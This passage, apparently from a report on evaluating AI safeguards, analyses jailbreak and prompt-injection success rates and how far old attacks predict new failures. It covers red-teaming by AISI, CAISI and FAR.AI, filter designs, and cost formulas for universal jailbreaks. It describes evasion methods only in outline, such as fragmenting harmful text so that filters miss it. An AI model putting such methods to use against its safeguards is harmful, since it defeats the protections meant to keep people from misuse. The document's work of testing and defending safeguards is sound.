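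In figures from July 2026, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini when only the first round was counted. Over 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues for the ICML machine-learning conference gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0%. They stopped at round 15 to save computing costs, while the success rate was still rising, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

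Repetition alone might explain the rise. Claude withstood all 315 first-round attacks, so by the rule of three the success rate per attempt is at most just under 1%. At that limit, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 13% of the time, more than the 7.9% observed. A separate experiment on three scenarios suggests that learning also mattered. Attackers given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when they could not.

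In another experiment on three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each round and in 31% when it remembered the conversation. An evaluator reading an earlier result needs to know which set-up the testers used, because an attacker who can open a new conversation will choose to face a defender without memory.

A small change in scoring can also make a test show no failures. In one scenario, the defender had to keep a vendor assessment confidential, and the main scoring rule counted no successful attacks in 45 contests. A broader rule, which searched the whole reply for the protected text, counted 24. Some replies only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, so 24 may be too high, but the original zero is weak evidence that nothing leaked. Evaluators should read a sample of the replies behind any perfect score.

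### When an old failure is informative

FAR.AI, an organisation that stress-tests AI systems, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, in May 2026. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyber attacks or terrorism. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, then tried a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, worked 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

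Testing only direct requests would have given V4-Pro a perfect score. The known failure of V3.2 was a much better guide. An earlier model from the same developer, DeepSeek R1, had also failed. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreaks on it and that all 50 worked. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) also found that weaknesses seen in earlier models persisted in the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers retrain at the time.

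An old failure is more reliable evidence than an old pass, because an attack that worked will probably keep working until someone fixes the weakness, while one new idea for an attack is enough to overturn a pass.

A calculation with invented figures shows how large the difference can be. Call a new model *soft* if an adaptive team with the stated budget would break it, and *hard* if the team would fail. The evaluator starts out thinking both are equally likely, then replays a set of old attacks. Because of scoring errors, these attacks appear to work on 2% of hard models. The table shows how the result should change the evaluator's opinion, depending on how often old attacks work on soft models.

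| Share of soft models on which an old attack works | Chance that the model is soft if an old attack works | Chance that the model is soft if none works |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 5% |
| 60% | 97% | 29% |
| 10% | 83% | 48% |

If old attacks succeed against nearly every soft model, a pass is as informative as a failure. If developers have patched most of the public attacks, as in the bottom row, a pass leaves the evaluator close to the original 50%, while a failure is still strong evidence. The results from Nasr and colleagues are close to the middle row. The AgentDojo template worked at least once on 20 of the 32 combinations of model and defence they tested, while the adaptive search succeeded in at least 47% of scenarios on all 32.

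### Cases where the asymmetry breaks down

Developers sometimes fix known failures. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood many attacks that had worked on its predecessor. Someone relying on the earlier results would have correctly predicted that the new model could be hijacked, but would have wrongly expected those attacks to work. The UK institute's testers have also taken longer to break successive generations of models, which suggests that some old jailbreaks no longer work.

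A failure in one company's model may also be weak evidence about another's. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They broke all 13, but some far more often than others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten the weaker models were not particularly likely to work on the more robust ones. Developers also differ greatly in how well they protect their models. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the price of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among the four tested.

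Jain and colleagues saw the same one-way pattern when they replayed successful attacks. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Across all pairs of different models, replayed attacks worked 12% of the time. Even against the model they had originally succeeded against, they worked only 67% of the time, because a model may answer the same input differently each time.

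Some passes hold up when the test is repeated. In one scenario from the same study, an attacker forged a reviewer's score to get a scientific paper accepted. Claude resisted in all 15 original contests and in all 120 contests of two later, larger batches, while Gemini often gave in. These passes came against attackers who adapted to Claude's replies, on the same model and task, so they are far better evidence than blocking a list of old prompts. However, language models wrote all the attacks, and a skilled person might have found something they missed.

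The difference in how well earlier failures and passes predict new results depends on where those earlier results came from. A failure is most predictive when it involves the same developer and a weakness nobody has reported fixing, or when the attack beat a more robust model than the one now being tested. A pass is most predictive when the attackers could adapt and neither the model nor its safeguards have changed since.

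An evaluator can replay attacks that worked in earlier tests before trying new ones. This takes little time, and if an old attack still works well enough to meet the agreed standard for success, the safeguard has already failed. The evaluator should repeat each old attack, since a single replay can fail by chance. If every replay had an independent 67% chance of working, three would all fail less than 4% of the time. Some attacks are much less reliable than others, so more repetitions may be worthwhile. If none of the old attacks works, the replays have ruled out some easily found failures, but the evaluator should still use the full budget for new attacks.

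### Whether evaluators underrate workarounds

Published tests have often made defences look stronger than they were. This is only indirect evidence that the people who run tests don't take workarounds seriously enough. None of the studies described above asked evaluators, before a red team started, how likely it was to succeed, and then compared their answers with what happened.

The 12 broken defences are part of that indirect evidence. Their designers reported low attack success rates that did not hold up against better attacks, but those reports don't show what the designers believed. Some may have expected a stronger attacker to break through and lacked the time or money to test it. Others may have chosen the benchmarks reviewers were used to seeing. Nasr and colleagues also chose which defences to attack, so the 12 aren't a random sample of evaluators' work.

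Analysts had adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a method for estimating how engineered systems fail, to estimate the risk of terrorist attacks. Barry Ezell and colleagues defended this practice, arguing that estimating what an attacker will do is not fundamentally different from estimating the chance of a natural disaster. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can respond to the estimate. For example, if experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the ranking would then be wrong because it was known.

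Another of their examples works even if the defender's estimates stay secret. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Without any defence, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would save 900,000 of those lives if the attacker used that plan, or lightly against both, which would save 800,000 whichever plan the attacker used. Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a conventional analysis recommends defending only against B.

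Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that B would fail, in which case the attacker would switch to A. Defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending lightly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The conventional analysis led to the wrong choice, even though both of its probabilities were correct, because it left out what the attacker could learn.

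Brown and Cox add that defending only against B would be right if the attacker's research could change the odds only slightly. Old test results are therefore most misleading when attackers can easily find out what works. With a public chatbot they usually can, by sending a request and risking the loss of an account. A developer who strengthens a safeguard only against last year's most successful jailbreak is like the defender who protects only against B.

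Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove anything about real risk analysis. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 research on political forecasting, which they summarised as finding that experts' probability judgements were slightly less useful than random guesses.

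The logical point applies directly to safety tests, since attackers on AI systems also learn and switch methods. The forecasting evidence applies much less directly, because Tetlock's experts predicted political events, not software failures, and usually could not run an experiment first. Poor forecasts can also err in either direction, so an evaluator could just as easily overrate workarounds and hold back a model that was safe enough to release.

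Developers could, with little effort, collect direct evidence of how well evaluators predict red-team results. Before each exercise, the evaluators would write down the probability that the team will break through within its budget. If their estimates averaged 10% over twenty exercises and the teams broke through in twelve, the developer would have good reason to distrust the evaluators' next 10% estimate.

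## Red-teaming against the safeguard as it stands

After replaying old attacks, testers have to search for new ones that work on the current safeguard. An unsuccessful search proves little unless the searchers were skilled and persistent.

### Who attacks, and what they know

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025 using a team with expertise in both AI red-teaming and biosecurity, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

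CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, shows why it matters to combine skills in cybersecurity and AI. The team found two software flaws and first concluded that other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a hijacking attack on the AI model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Software specialists alone might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, and specialists in jailbreaks might never have looked for them.

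AISI's testers knew far more about the defence than a customer could. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI similar access to its filters. The testers could build an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against one layer of protection after another while watching the filters' scores. Testers who see the scores can tell whether their last change of wording helped, so they get more out of each hour than a customer who sees only a refusal.

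But with this much help, the testers' hours no longer measure how long an outsider would need. OpenAI had also switched off account bans for AISI. According to OpenAI, by the end of the 2025 tests, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned. That is plausible but untested, since the bans were off. A developer could test it by giving a second team ordinary accounts with bans on and a hint about the weakness the first team found, then timing how long the second team takes to find it.

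Exercises also differ in length. AISI worked on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week, and OpenAI counted more than 5,000 further hours in three other testing campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records that four private organisations had more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026, to test GPT-5.6, a family of models whose most capable member is called Sol. OpenAI prefers testers who have worked on its earlier releases because they bring techniques from that work. They may also bring blind spots from it, so it is worth including at least one team that is new to the system.

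### Confirming a break, fixing it and attacking again

Red teams produce many attacks that look like universal jailbreaks but turn out to be narrow or useless. For GPT-5.6, an attack first had to get prohibited answers to several requests, and the answers were graded against written criteria. OpenAI then tried the more promising attacks on longer tests such as CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take a model hundreds of steps. These tests also showed whether the model kept its skills while jailbroken.

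The best jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search barely reduced those skills. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% under the jailbreak at first and 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

The fall from 10% to 0% is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI used the same attack to guide the repair and to measure it, which makes the second measurement a static test. The attackers need a chance to revise their method against the repaired system. AISI had that chance in 2025, when it attacked OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. This process produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by retraining its filters and to others by changing how it enforced its policies. Several flaws were in the product's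 configuration, which let harmful text enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing only the model and its filters would have missed them.

A repair that blocks only one version of an attack can be easy to work around, because an attacker who already has a working method may need only to vary it slightly. When government testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations from Anthropic's filters, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, rather than just training the filters to spot that disguise. After each repair, testers should try close variants of the old attack before they look for new ideas.

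Red-teamers also need to test the version that customers will get. In tests of GPT-5.5, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour result therefore applies to an earlier version, and the effect of the updates remained unconfirmed.

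### How long jailbreaks take

According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested by December 2025. AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to one model. These jailbreaks reliably produced prohibited information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give.

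The time its experts needed varied a great deal.

| Comparison | Shorter search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Two companies' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | more than ten times as long |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight model against well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

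The top row is the source of the widely quoted 40-fold rise in the effort needed for a jailbreak. The improvement is real. The tester broke the older model with a publicly known attack that worked on 98% of requests. No public attack was good enough for the newer model, so the tester had to invent one, which worked on 89%. Between the two models, several companies had added layers of protection, including monitoring answers in real time and fixing reported jailbreaks faster.

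The 40-fold figure is much less certain than the direction of the difference. If each time comes from a single search, and the chance of success per hour stays constant within each search, a 42-fold difference is compatible with a true ratio of average search times from about 1.1 to 1,600. The comparison also depends on what other people have published, because once somebody posts the seven-hour attack online, the next attacker may need only ten minutes.

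The other rows show that the improvement is limited to particular subjects. Companies often build extra filters for one subject, which leaves others less protected, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Subjects with many legitimate uses are also harder to protect. A security engineer and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock, whereas few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen spread more easily. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 fit this pattern. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological material and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber material, so the share it missed was almost four times as large for cyber.

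More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work with the leading companies, Xander Davies says that attacks also become more sophisticated as defences improve.

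An evaluator should treat "jailbreaks now take seven hours" as a statement about one company's protection of one subject, and infer very little from it about a different company or about cyber attacks on the same model.

### The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

The tests of GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026 show how much slower progress has been in cybersecurity. OpenAI described the safeguards as its most robust yet and estimated that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. AISI tested them over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model used tools, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them, and they appeared not to reduce the model's hacking ability on public benchmarks.

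Before release, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI had reported. AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones, which seems reasonable given that every earlier round had found jailbreaks.

Whether the result counts against the release depends on what the developer claims about its safeguards. OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. AISI's testers had the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and immediate feedback on what the filters had flagged. An outsider without those advantages would probably take longer, perhaps much longer. But the result is hard to reconcile with a claim that the safeguards would hold up against skilled attackers for weeks, unless the developer can show that the testers were fast mostly because of their extra access.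 OpenAI does not give the time for each round, which would have helped show whether the repairs worked, because successful repairs should make each search longer than the last.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company put a newer version of Sol into ChatGPT on 6 August but kept the July version in Codex, its coding product. Two versions were then in use, so anyone who cites the July tests should also say which version of Sol they mean.

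### Anthropic's filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports thousands of hours of red-teaming, an unusually large amount, on one type of safeguard. Anthropic built the safeguard from filters trained on artificial examples, which it generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. One filter checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. When a new threat appears, the company can revise the constitution and generate new training examples.

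CAISI and AISI attacked several versions of the filters over a long period, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found vulnerabilities before release and were still finding them afterwards. Some of their universal jailbreaks split harmful text into harmless-looking fragments within a longer passage. A filter that judges each piece of text separately has trouble catching these.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor that reads the model's answer together with the whole conversation. A filter that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a second filter that uses more. Along with other changes, this cut compute to a fortieth of what the full-conversation filter would need on its own. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an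 undefended model would give.

This is a strong result, but its demanding definition of success leaves out narrow jailbreaks. An attack that fully answered seven of the eight questions would not have counted. If all 1,700 hours went into the final version and the chance of success was constant, it is implausible that finding a jailbreak that answers all eight would take less than about 570 hours on average. The criminal group in the earlier example, with 200 hours, could still have up to a 30% chance of finding one.

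The rate of blocked requests measures how much this protection inconveniences ordinary users. It matters because a filter that refused everything would pass any red-team test. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of traffic it blocked wrongly would be lower.

### Experts, bounties, competitions and automated search

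AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence that small expert teams are effective. AISI reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its biosecurity tests with the two companies. With good access, such a team can understand a defence well enough to exploit the way its parts interact. But a small team can only draw on a limited range of ideas and languages.

A bounty pays outsiders for each valid break. Anthropic finds that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at complex and subtle attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warn that sorting the reports can take considerable resources. An unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret, because hundreds of skilled people may have tried and failed, or the prize may have been too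 small for anyone to spend a weekend on it. The developer cannot tell which unless participants log their hours.

Open competitions produce more data. AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI ran one in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules. It covered 22 models and drew 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Every model failed some of the time. As in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the average success rate is a poor guide to what the best attackers can do. The collection of working attacks is more valuable, because researchers can run them on many models and compare the results. But competitors concentrate on what earns points, and a competition will seldom reveal a weakness in something its organisers did not think to include.

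Programs can search for longer than people can. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one A100, a standard AI chip, for about 80 years. OpenAI argues that automated search explores patterns human testers can't reach and finds failures sooner, while people contribute creative attacks that programs might not anticipate (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity*, 2026). AISI's results support the point about people, since its team kept finding universal jailbreaks in a system that had been the target of this search.

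Combining people and programs may be most productive. Government testers working with Anthropic built a system that improved a mediocre jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one. FAR.AI likewise found far more jailbreaks when experts guided how known techniques were combined than when a program combined them at random. Automated search also suits the tedious work of repeating attacks after every fix, and OpenAI planned to keep its own search running after release.

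### When the search finds nothing

When a red team fails to break a safeguard, it is reasonable to suspect that the team was weak, as the results for Sol show. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that 1,500 attacks on Sol, assembled from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, produced no universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in the same model in every round. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI was testing resistance to known techniques and presents its standard as a minimum, AISI had inside information, and OpenAI had worked to block the particular attacks AISI reported before the release. But a reader who saw only FAR.AI's result could easily have concluded that Sol had no universal jailbreaks that skilled attackers could find.

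The suspicion is easier to judge if the red team records the hours each person worked, the approaches they tried, and when they last had a new idea. Hours alone can overstate how much a team searched, since it may have spent the last hundred rewording one attack.

The developer can also measure the team's skill directly by planting several flaws in a copy of the safeguard, for instance by switching off one of a filter's rules, without telling the testers where they are. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the safeguard has a real, findable flaw. If the team finds 80% of the planted flaws but no real one, and real flaws are equally hard to find, that estimate should fall to about 17%. If the team finds only 10% of the planted flaws, it should fall only to about 47%.

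With only ten planted flaws, a team that finds eight could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The planted flaws may also be too easy, because the organisers could only plant weaknesses they had thought of. A low score is therefore a good reason to distrust a clean result, but a high score is only modestly reassuring.

Testers can estimate how many unplanted flaws they have missed by comparing the results of two independent teams. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, with 6 in common. Team A then found 60% of team B's flaws. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. If they had only one flaw in common,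 the estimated total would be 120, with 99 still to find.

The method tends to overestimate coverage because both teams find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap. The overestimate is worse if the teams trained together or shared notes. If neither team finds anything, there is no overlap to calculate with, and the evaluator has to go back to judging the teams' hours and skill.

### When to stop

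Red-teaming to find flaws for the developer to fix needs a different stopping rule from red-teaming to reach a verdict. While the developer is still changing the safeguards, testers can stop whenever further hours would be better spent on repairs. For a verdict, the developer has to freeze the system and follow a stopping rule set beforehand, like the one in the 200-hour example.

Neither rule allows an exercise to end just because the success rate has become stable. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves computing time by ending evaluation runs once an estimate is precise or stable enough. This makes sense for measuring how often a model does something, but not for finding a first jailbreak, because the success rate stays at zero until someone finds one.

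A series of quick breaks can justify ending the testing of a safeguard early. Suppose testers need six hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, roughly what AISI needed for GPT-5.5. That average would have to rise to about 290 hours, nearly 50 times as long, for the system to have even a 50% chance of surviving a 200-hour test. If three or four rounds of repairs have not noticeably lengthened the search, another patch is unlikely to achieve that increase. The developer would do better to redesign the safeguard or drop the claim that it can withstand such a test.

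## Measuring what an attack costs

A safeguard that can be broken may still be worth having if breaking it takes more effort or money than attackers will spend. An attack success rate doesn't measure either. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

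In computer security, a system's *work factor* is the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations each attack uses. They ran three known kinds of attack on small open-weight models. On one model without safety training, all three eventually succeeded on every request, but to succeed on half of the requests, the least efficient attack needed more than six times as much computation as the most efficient.

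Their results also show that the cost of attacking a model depends on the attack. Extra safety training for the model Qwen3-4B made one attack about 40% more expensive, but another attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. An attacker will use the cheapest attack that works, so evaluators should report the lowest cost they find and the attack that achieved it.

Counting operations is practical when testers run the model themselves. Customers of a commercial model can't see the operations, and the count leaves out human work. Evaluators of commercial models mostly count attempts, hours or dollars instead. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reviewed the field and found no consensus on how to define the difficulty of breaking a language model.

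### Attempts, hours and dollars

The simplest improvement on a single success rate is to report how often an attacker succeeds within k attempts. Bengio and colleagues reported that prompt injection attacks succeeded within ten attempts about half the time, and that this rate was falling slightly. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 6.7% chance of success.

The security company Gray Swan has since found large differences between models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, 15 prompt-injection attacks were enough to compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Assuming independence again, an attacker would need about 450 attempts for an even chance of compromising Argon and about four for Nemotron. The estimate of 450 extrapolates far beyond the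 15 attempts Gray Swan made, and an attacker who learns from failures might need many fewer.

Attempts also differ in length, from a single message to a long conversation. Cisco tested 15 commercial models both ways, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with one message and 73% of the time over several. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages, but longer attacks succeeded less often against it than against any other model, about 8% of the time. A figure for success within ten attempts is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester describes what an attempt involved.

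Expert hours are closer to what a serious attacker has to supply, and AISI's rise from ten minutes to seven hours is measured this way. But the result depends on whose hours the tester counts. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a test of Anthropic's filters worked about 3,700 hours in total and found one fully universal jailbreak. That total includes the hours of everyone who failed. Because the test lasted seven days, a single talented attacker can have worked at most 168 hours.

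In principle, an evaluator can express computing and labour in money and compare the total directly with an attack budget. Since an attacker usually needs only one reliable jailbreak, the natural measure is the expected cost of finding the first one. In practice, testers can price model use quite precisely but have little basis for pricing labour.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed ratings instead. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft that scores cyber jailbreaks from zero to three on four scales: capability gained over other available tools, range of tasks covered, ease of use and ease of discovery. Ratings can reflect skill that nobody can price. However, the difference in cost between a one and a two may be much larger or smaller than between a two and a three, so an evaluator can't compare a rating with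 a $20,000 budget.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 prices jailbreaks in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and built software to combine them. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 designed by one experienced red-teamer, each a *candidate* for a universal jailbreak.

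The test set contained 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of them asked for technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half were more general but plainly harmful. Trying every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team worked in three stages:

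1. Each candidate got eight requests per domain and went forward in any domain where it worked on at least four.
2. The survivors got 24 different requests in that domain and went forward if they worked on at least 12.
3. The remaining candidates got all 72 requests. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it worked on at least 75%, or 54 of them.

The first stage took 60,000 attempts per model. A small screen like this discards few good candidates. A candidate that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing, while one that works on 10% has about a 0.5% chance.

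| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The counts understate how much the expert red-teamer helped, because the expert's pool was half the size. The share of candidates that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The expert used techniques that had worked in the past and did not tailor them to any model. Success rates in the two pools also followed almost the same pattern across models and domains, so the expert seems to have exploited known weak points more efficiently, without finding new kinds of weakness.

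A simpler test without jailbreaks would have missed most of this. When Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no jailbreak, Gemini and Sol each complied with one request, so they look equally safe on this test. Grok complied with 15 and Claude with none.

Grok 4.5 resisted jailbreaks better than Grok 4.3 in biology, but not in the other four domains. The expert's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 had as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall. The developer's filters may explain part of this difference. With no jailbreak in use, they blocked more than 80% of biology requests to Grok 4.5 before the model answered, but none of the cyber or explosives requests. Averaging the five domains could have hidden the difference between biology and the rest.

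### How the cost formula works

Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found gives the averages in the table. Timm and colleagues also use a formula to estimate what an attacker would spend before finding one universal jailbreak. The imagined attacker takes candidates in random order, tries each on eight requests, tests the survivors thoroughly and stops at the first that passes. In simplified notation,

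cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

**The price of an attempt, c,** is the average charge for sending one request and receiving the answer. It depends on the developer's price list as well as the safeguard. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per unit of text as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site OODA Loop. If the two had identical safeguards and wrote equally long answers, Astra would appear 2.5 times as expensive to jailbreak.

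Every candidate gets eight screening attempts. The share s that passes gets another 95, for a total of 103, so the average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + 95s.

The 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. The attacker wants to distinguish a candidate that works on 75% of requests from one that works on 85%. The calculation allows a 5% chance of passing the weaker candidate and requires an 80% chance of passing the stronger one. With n requests, the pass mark must therefore lie 1.645 standard errors above 75% and 0.842 standard errors below 85%. The standard errors are √(0.75 × 0.25 / n), or 0.433/√n, and √(0.85 × 0.15 / n), or 0.357/√n. The two distances must add up to ten percentage points:

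(1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.357) / √n = 0.10.

This gives √n = 10.13 and n = 102.6, which rounds up to 103 requests. That number depends heavily on the margin chosen. Detecting a difference of five points would take 441 requests, and detecting a difference of 20 points would take 21. The estimated cost changes roughly in proportion to the number of requests.

Each domain had only 72 requests, so the team could not have run this test on its own data. The formula instead estimates each candidate's chance of passing from its measured success rate. It also sets the pass mark at 78 successes out of 103, although a 5% error rate requires about 85. A candidate that works on 75% of requests would reach 78 nearly half the time. An adjustment that marks down borderline candidates only partly offsets the low pass mark.

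An attacker can expect to try about V / W candidates before one passes both the screen and the full test. V is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both. If the chances of 1,000 candidates add up to 20, the attacker can expect to try about 50.

**Redundancy (R)** raises the cost when the successful candidates resemble each other. The resemblance between two candidates is the number of techniques they share divided by the number of distinct techniques in the pair, leaving out any that every candidate contains. Two candidates with four techniques each and three in common score 3/5, or 0.6. If ten equally good candidates all score 0.6 with each other, they count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 separate ideas. Dividing ten by that count before rounding gives an R of 6.4. If the candidates share nothing, R is 1.

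Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost of an attack that skips the screen and gives every candidate the full 103 attempts. The table leaves out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak in any model.

| Model and method | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, no screen | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Grok 4.5, with screen | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
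| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

For chemical requests to Grok, screening cuts the cost from $719 to $102, about sevenfold. If the other factors hardly change, the attacker makes about 14.6 attempts per candidate instead of 103. Setting 8 + 95s equal to 14.6 gives s = 0.07, so about 7% of candidates pass the screen. Screening saves more when fewer candidates pass, and for cyber requests to Gemini it cuts the cost nearly elevenfold. The safeguards and the attacks are the same with or without screening, so an evaluator who assumed that the attacker doesn't screen would overestimate the cost several times over.

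### Why the average and the estimate differ

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives the cost of jailbreaking Grok in the cyber domain as $24, the average spending per jailbreak found. The formula gives $206.

The estimate differs from the average because it assumes a different testing procedure, gives borderline successes less weight and multiplies the result by R. The difference is not explained by the attacker needing only one jailbreak. If 63 of 1,000 candidates work and the attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes after about 16 candidates on average, roughly the same as 1,000 divided by 63.

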